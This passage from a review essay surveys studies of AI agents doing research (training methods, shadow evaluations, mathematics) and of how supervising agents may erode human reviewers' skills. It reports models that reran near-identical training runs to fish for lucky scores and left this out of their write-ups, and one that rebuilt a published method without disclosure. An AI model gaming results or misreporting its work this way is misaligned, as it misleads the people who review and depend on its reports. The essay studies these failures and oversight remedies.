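In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could match a human discovery, the recently published training technique SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each received 3,000 hours of GPU time, without internet access, to develop a new technique that beat a strong existing baseline.

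GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. Adjusted for the extra time, it achieved 15%. The model also seems to have copied earlier methods that it had access to. Fable 5 reached about 2%, which is no real improvement.

Both models also overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If a method has no effect and its score varies randomly with a standard deviation of σ, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5σ above the true value. Fable 5 described the repeats in its record as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its write-up at all. A person reviewing the final claims would have needed the list of runs to notice the problem.

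This is evidence from one technique in one field, and the standard was high because Owen and Bye chose a method already known to work. Most ideas that human researchers try do not work. A fairer comparison would give human teams the same brief and computing time.

The newer models' results are harder to attribute to a lack of ideas, because GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither fully matched the original, so agents still have trouble carrying out a research idea even when they know it.

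### Two research questions and their original authors

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the result as if reviewing for a leading conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data no longer resembles the data it was built on.

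The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus GPU time. It reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. Its initial hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with. Yet the authors gave its persona paper 2 out of 6 and its other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

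The agent's trouble began when early experiments failed. It tested its ideas on small datasets that were hand-picked or synthetic, and dropped an idea as soon as a test went badly. On the second question, it rejected all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed signals don't show that every signal fails. In the persona project, the agent had planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours but settled on one after five hours.

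The agent also had plenty of warning. It sent its drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of itself that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but they also raised minor complaints, and the agent gave them all similar weight. It responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Both projects ended with more than half of the money for model use unspent.

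These failures suggest that an expert would have been more useful when the agent was about to abandon its best idea than at the start, when the expert would have found little wrong with the question or the starting hypotheses. At the later point, the expert could have asked whether the experiment was large enough to justify abandoning the idea. In AutoResearchClaw, the decision to abandon an idea comes at stage 15, just after CoPilot brings in a person to look at the results.

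Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. They had also spent months on their own answers, so they may have disliked a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. The team also required the agent to write a paper and gave it no way to report that it had failed, which may have encouraged the sweeping negative conclusion.

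A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had most of the same faults. GPT-5.6 Sol found and used real data that had shifted over time, which Opus had mostly not done. But it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, largely on trying hypotheses, and had little left for the one it chose.

All of these models are now out of date. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The same limit may have reduced Fable 5's performance in Owen and Bye's experiment, in which case its 2% result understates what the underlying model could do.

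### Faults in the setup reported as findings

Agents also mistake flaws in their own experiments for findings. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the same fault in a much larger study, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall. Over twelve weeks, agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models. At one point, agents plotted thousands of errors from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed.

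Human researchers often make that last mistake too, and a written rule against it would fit in one sentence, so this part of the weakness could disappear quickly. Agents will take longer to recognise which odd results come from a broken setup, because they need to know what a working experiment of that kind normally produces.

### New constructions for old problems

The strongest evidence that agents can do more than routine work comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from its AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a computer-checkable version. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than a standard approximation unless P = NP.

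In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages about the proof from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", different from the "long code" and "short code" familiar in the field. A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy for a quick test to detect errors.

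Later that month, AI overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. According to the hypothesis, any method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c greater than zero. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a method that, for every such c, takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm without human input.

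These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI only recombines what already exists. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, jokes that AI merely combines known ideas and writes them up badly, whereas most mathematicians have new ideas and write them up well. The models were also not just following expert opinion, since the AI's answer to a problem about building quantum operations, which Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, was the opposite of what most people in the field expected.

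But people had posed all of these problems and had already done much of the work of deciding that they mattered. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains why he and Andris Ambainis cared about a conjecture that they posed in 2009 and that AI has now proved. The conjecture is a technical statement about how much a single variable can influence certain polynomials. It mattered because they had shown, 17 years before the proof, that it would rule out a large class of quantum speed-ups on most inputs if true.

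Posing problems and solving them overlap. A long proof requires choosing definitions and intermediate claims, which is problem framing on a small scale, and the new code is an example. An intermediate claim is worth proving if it helps to prove the theorem, but a researcher choosing what to study next has no such fixed target.

The proofs also show poor judgement about readers. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help and its citations often irrelevant. Gasarch notes that a colleague, Lance Fortnow, asked Claude for a clearer version and got one, and wonders why OpenAI hadn't done the same. Asking for better work may be enough to fix some apparent weaknesses. But in Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents rewrote their papers for readability on request, and the graders still found them obscure.

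Experts have a poor record of forecasting these changes. In January 2026, Gasarch thought a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was 10 to 20 years away. That record is a reason to distrust confident claims about what models will never do, but it doesn't show that models will soon choose good questions.

### Research ideas before and after the experiment

An early study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), compared a language model's ideas with those of 49 experts in language processing. Surprisingly, reviewers who did not know the source rated the model's ideas as more novel, at about 5.6 out of 10 compared with 4.8. Most of the experts had thought of their idea for the study, so these were probably not their best. The model also repeated itself, and only about 200 of 4,000 ideas on a topic were distinct.

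In a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers had 43 experts each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either a model or a human. Once reviewers could see the results, the scores of the model's ideas fell much further than those of the human ideas, and the model's lead disappeared. Ratings of a proposal are therefore weak evidence of its value. The models in that experiment are now two years old, but the lesson probably still applies.

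Ahmad and colleagues' study provides newer evidence. The laboratories set the topics, and the agents developed their own studies within them. Maier reports a comparison of 125 agent studies with 166 human papers on continual learning, the study of how models can learn new things without forgetting old ones.

| | Human papers | Agent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 90% | 20% |
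| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 76% | 11% |

Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test environment the agents had built, and offered no solution. But comparing them with the human papers is unfair to the agents, because the human papers had all passed review at major conferences, which select for novelty and good results, and the agent studies had gone through no such selection.

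A fairer comparison matched 202 agent studies with unselected human preprints from the same months. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale, and the agent papers scored about two points higher for rigour. Two Gemini models graded the papers from the text alone, so the small gap in novelty is also uncertain. The true difference is probably between the results of these two comparisons.

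More agents will not necessarily produce more varied ideas. In controlled trials within the same project, agents that could see each other's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring alternatives.

Agents can also propose useful next steps from existing work. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a model on the data and code of thousands of economics articles. For 923 articles, it developed an extension that was not in the original and fitted the article's goals and assumptions. Schwartz worked as a contractor for Anthropic on the project. A model can therefore find further questions within goals and assumptions that economists have set, but the count does not show how many of these extensions economists would find worth pursuing.

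### Who set the problem and who could check the answer

Agents improve fastest where people set the goal and measure success directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours to speed up a training script using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours.

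The table sorts the main results by who set the problem and how anyone could judge success.

| Work | Who set the problem | How to check success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games and 3-SAT | People, years earlier | A program checks the proof | Solved |
| Faster training script (METR) | People | Measure the running time | 1.8 times faster progress with the newer model |
| New training method (Owen and Bye) | People | Compare scores from costly, noisy runs | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
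| Epoch's own tasks (Hong) | People | Grade by hand against criteria | Below the employee standard |
| Two unpublished questions (Kirgis and colleagues) | People | Ask the original authors | Both rejected |
| Continual learning (Maier) | People chose the topic, agents the study | Rerun the code, then judge its value | 20% introduced something new |

Agents usually do best when a person has stated the problem and a machine can check the answer. Owen and Bye's experiment does not fit this pattern well, because both models did badly even though people had set the problem and the models could measure their own scores. A likely reason is that the check was less reliable than a proof checker, which gives the same result every time, so resubmitting a failed proof gains nothing. A training run takes hours and returns a score that depends partly on luck, so a model can mislead itself or its reader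 by running it again.

The apparent gap between mathematics and other research may have other causes. The 3-SAT result came from an internal research model, while Owen and Bye tested models that anyone could use. AI companies also announce the problems their models solve, but outsiders rarely learn how many the models tried and failed to solve. Epoch chose its tasks in advance and reported the failures, as did Kirgis and colleagues. Some of the gap must come from this difference in reporting.

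None of these studies let agents choose a question freely and later assessed whether it had been worth asking, so Zhang's claim about problem framing is largely untested.

### Whether training can teach judgement

Developers improve models by rewarding good output, which requires some way to recognise it. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable automatic judge of research quality could bring rapid progress. The agent correctly rejected all of its own drafts when it reviewed them, but every draft was poor, so it remains unknown whether it would have recognised a good paper.

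Other automatic reviewers did less well. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, one of the outside tools in the study, recommended accepting early drafts of work that the experts later rejected. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* also warns against trusting that tool on its own. In Ahmad and colleagues' project, agent referees that read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. They raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the weakness, so their objections barely distinguished corrected drafts from faulty ones.

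The referees' comments became much more useful once a guest editor turned 276 criticisms into tests and ran them on the original data. Major criticisms overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120. Training with such tests could probably improve how agents interpret results, since a test can show that a conclusion is wrong, but it is much harder to write a test for whether the question mattered.

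Training against a poor judge could even make matters worse. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is one commentator's impression, but it matches the expected result of such training.

People who expect agents' judgement to keep improving can reply that human researchers also learn judgement from slow and noisy feedback. A scientist sees the outcome of perhaps a few dozen projects in a career, while a model can learn from millions of papers and from what later researchers did with them. This is a serious argument, but the published record includes very few of the projects that researchers wisely dropped.

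### What would settle the matter

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and finds its remaining weaknesses harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors. Weaknesses that people cannot describe are also difficult to test for at a checkpoint.

Repeating the same tests on each new model would show a trend. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5, so later ratings could show which kinds of task are becoming more automated. Tests like Owen and Bye's need new material every time, because newer models had probably been trained on the paper they were supposed to rediscover. Shadow evaluations would need a steady supply of unpublished questions, as well as authors willing to spend days grading.

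The disagreement about framing needs a different test. Experts and agents would each choose questions in the same field, with the same data and budget. An editor would put all the proposals into one style, and research teams would carry out a random selection without knowing whether an expert or an agent had written each one. Two or three years later, judges who also did not know the source would assess whether the results held up and whether other researchers had used them.

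Such a trial would have to be large. If 30% of the experts' questions led to something valuable, compared with 15% of the agents', an 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 240 projects, 120 from each source. The follow-up to Si and colleagues' study had 43. If the agents' questions did equally well in a trial of this size, the case for requiring a human to approve the choice of question would rest on who has the right to decide rather than who decides better.

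The models in the trial would be several generations old by the time the results arrived. Researchers could get results in weeks instead of years by taking a model whose training data ended on a known date, having it rank real grant proposals from that time, and comparing its ranking with the funding panel's and with what the projects later achieved. This test would cover only funded proposals, since nobody knows how the rejected ones would have turned out.

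## Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill to oversee them

As long as agents make some bad judgments, workflows will need people who can recognize them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them.

The person who checks an agent is usually also the person who wants the job done, so they have to approve actions, judge results and foresee problems while pursuing their own goal. They also face more material than they can read, including the agent's reasoning, plans, tool choices and exchanges with other agents. Even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, may be impossible to answer in practice. People in this position take shortcuts, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents then weakens the knowledge and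 critical habits needed to review the work properly.

Poor review could also make the agents worse. Developers often train and evaluate models on signals such as user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which makes the next review harder. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a potential feedback loop.

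Their position paper cites evidence on lost skills, much of it about students, essay writers and operators of older automated systems. For agents, it relies largely on developers' own accounts, including the interviews at Microsoft that Passi helped conduct.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the same problem in industrial control rooms. Engineers automate a plant because they see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, but leave the operator every task they don't know how to automate. Usually that means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

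Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move an industrial plant smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people remember best what they use often. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

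Even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display where little happens for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to do the monitoring, and then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The computer also makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more information, so the operator can't check each decision and can only judge whether the overall result seems acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

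Only part of this applies to review checkpoints. A plant operator may have seconds to act, but a research workflow can wait for days while a reviewer catches up on what the agent did. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. This favours checkpoints over watching an agent live, although the extra time does not restore skills that reviewers have lost.

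### The verification gap

Zhang, the sociologist behind scholar-skill, worries about a similar problem in research, a "verification gap" in which people who took no part in producing a piece of work cannot reliably verify it. For example, a researcher who has never sorted interview passages by theme could not tell whether an agent had found the right themes.

Zhang's claim is too strong if taken literally. Seto did not write the script that miscounted the Superfund sites, and Rudge had no part in Deloitte's report, yet both found errors. Zhang also claims, more plausibly, that people who never do a kind of task cannot evaluate it. Both cases are consistent with this, since Seto knew how the database worked and Rudge knew the field.

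Even this claim has clear exceptions, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. A 3-SAT problem with 100 variables and 400 conditions has about 10³⁰ possible settings, but anyone can check a proposed answer by going through the 400 conditions. Someone who couldn't plan an airline's crew schedule can still check that nobody is on two flights at once.

Another of Zhang's examples is the variance inflation factor, which measures how much the overlap between predictors in a statistical model increases the variance of an estimate. The formula is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one predictor's variation that the others account for, so an R² of 0.9 gives a factor of 10. Zhang argues that a researcher who has never calculated this by hand cannot assess an agent's diagnostics. But software has done this arithmetic for decades, and a reviewer mainly needs to understand what a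 factor of 10 means for the conclusion.

The claim is most convincing where only an expert can tell whether the work is right. Zhang is probably right, for example, that a student who has only ever run the software won't notice when an agent judges a policy's effect using an unsuitable comparison group. Easy checks also often catch only some errors. Seto's totals revealed the miscount, but matching totals would not have proved that every site was in the right group.

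### Endoscopists before and after AI

Experts may lose a skill that beginners may never acquire. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss among 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. Because it was active only on certain days, the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

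The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Lost skill may not fully explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, who may have had fewer adenomas. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period, although trials suggest that AI usually raises the rate by about 8 points. A change in patients could explain this, but so could doctors becoming less careful both with and without AI. About two-thirds of the drop came from five doctors whose combined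 rate had started at 37.5%, far above the others', so part of the drop may have been a return to their normal rate.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of nearly 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. If so, their attention might recover within days, without the retraining that a lost skill would need, but the study did not test recovery.

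Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline over three years at a single centre where half the examination rooms had AI. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, matched so that the patients examined with and without AI were similar. The study included 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the centre introduced AI kept improving without it, and the others showed no significant change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that developers of the AI system were on the study team.

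Neither study had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Ordinary practice could have hidden a small loss of skill over three years, and a change in patients could have produced an apparent loss over three months.

Looking for adenomas resembles reviewing an agent's work, since both involve searching mostly normal material for something wrong. But the doctors still did every examination themselves. People who review agents may stop doing the underlying work altogether, so they could lose more skill.

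### Programmers learning a new library

The clearest evidence of failure to acquire a skill comes from *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. The tasks used Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the other group, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so the average AI user scored below about three-quarters of the people who worked without it. With 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI users were not significantly faster.

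The gap was largest for debugging and smallest for reading code. Reviewers need both skills. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI got better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
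| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The last row counts against the strong form of Zhang's claim, because those two people understood code they had not written. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been more curious or able to begin with.

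The experiment lasted about an hour and did not involve an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because users don't have to think about what to ask. The participants could already program, and the results do not suggest that they lost this skill.

### Puzzles, reading and contests

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people put six objects in order from a set of clues, first alone, then with or without help, then alone again. Help came from a simulated AI that revealed the correct position of one object. Each correct puzzle earned one point, and the researchers set the penalty for each request for help at either 0.1 or 0.18 points.

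All three groups improved. Between the first and last phases, the number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This order is consistent with easy help slowing learning, but a gap as large as the one between no help and cheap help would arise by chance about one time in five. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made little difference. People chose how long to work alone, so their larger gains may also reflect motivation.

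Help from AI can also reduce the effort people make afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading experiment with 168 people in which those who had used AI solved 76% of the final problems once it was removed, compared with 89% in the control group. They also skipped more problems. Since people don't lose the ability to read in a few minutes, they probably gave up sooner. A reviewer who gives up sooner will miss faults even if their skills haven't declined.

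*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, over a much longer period, from 2018 to 2025. Skill grew more slowly among users whose practice records suggested that AI was replacing practice, except among those who appeared on team lists for major contests that ban AI. The paper's explanation is that these contests select people who use AI to supplement their practice. The study inferred AI use from the records, so the link between AI use and skill growth is uncertain.

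None of these studies measured how many faults people catch before and after months of reviewing agents. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the general problem that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' usage data cover many people but do not show what they have learned. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

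### Remedies for developers and employers

Mitchell and colleagues list remedies for the companies that build agents and for those that use them. The evidence for most is indirect.

| Remedy | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Friction at chosen points | Reviewers record their own answer before seeing the agent's | Less over-reliance in earlier studies of AI advice; weak support from the puzzle experiment |
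| Views that restore awareness | A diagram of the agent's steps | Higher catch rates in short experiments; no measure of lasting skill |
| Rotation and breaks | Reviewers alternate between work with and without the agent | Needs testing on people who review agents |
| Training to notice fatigue | Reviewers learn to recognise when they have stopped reading critically | Needs testing on people who review agents |
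| Practice without the agent | Researchers run some analyses themselves | Conflicting results from endoscopy |

Recording an answer before seeing the agent's guards against anchoring, the tendency to agree with the first answer one sees. A reviewer who had written down "181 sites" before opening the grouped Superfund table would have noticed the miscount immediately. Developers could also have the agent ask reviewers, before an important approval, what evidence would change their minds. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, so these extra steps are best kept for a few important decisions.

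In the experiments, clearer displays such as workflow diagrams and organised evidence helped reviewers catch faults. But Bainbridge suggested that a display that is very easy to understand may teach people less about the system over time, because they remember information better when they have had to think about it.

Both Bainbridge and Zhang recommend regular practice. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impossible. Zhang advises researchers to run some regressions themselves and sometimes write a draft before reading the agent's. The endoscopy studies happen to test this idea, because doctors in both continued to do about half their examinations without AI, and detection fell in one study but not in the other.

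Practice without AI may also be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Practice adds proportionally more time as agents get faster. Suppose a task takes five days by hand and half a day with an agent. Doing one task in 20 by hand raises the total time for all 20 from 10 days to 14.5.

Employers could look for signs of fading attention, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to the measure, for example by leaving a page open without reading it. They also suggest planting known errors and giving reviewers who miss them a break or more training. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Planting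 errors rarely and revealing each one right after the review should reduce that risk.

A separate reviewer who gains nothing from approving the work would solve the problem of one person being both user and inspector, but a lone researcher like Seto may not have a second qualified person to ask. Zhang proposes that students do some tasks without agents until they have shown they can do them.

### New skills in place of old ones

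Some of the lost skills may no longer matter. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because remembering a language's syntax will matter less as AI writes more code. People who work with agents may instead get better at specifying a task, designing tests and knowing where errors tend to occur. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often, which may mean they now focus their attention where it is more useful.

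Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a person using a search engine evaluates results, whereas a person overseeing an agent must authorise its actions while keeping track of a long plan. This argument is strongest for live supervision, because a reviewer at a checkpoint has a finished table or draft to evaluate, which is more like evaluating search results.

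Today's experienced users mostly learned their trade before agents could do it, which is a harder problem for the optimistic view. Bainbridge made the same point about plants whose monitors had once run them by hand, and warned that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Supervisors who have never done the work may still learn to judge it. The two programmers who questioned the AI's code seem to have done so, though two cases are limited evidence.

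An employer could test this with new staff. One group would spend its first six months doing the work by hand, and the other would supervise agents from the start. Both groups would then review the same sample of agent work, which would contain planted errors, and the employer could compare their catch rates and false alarm rates.
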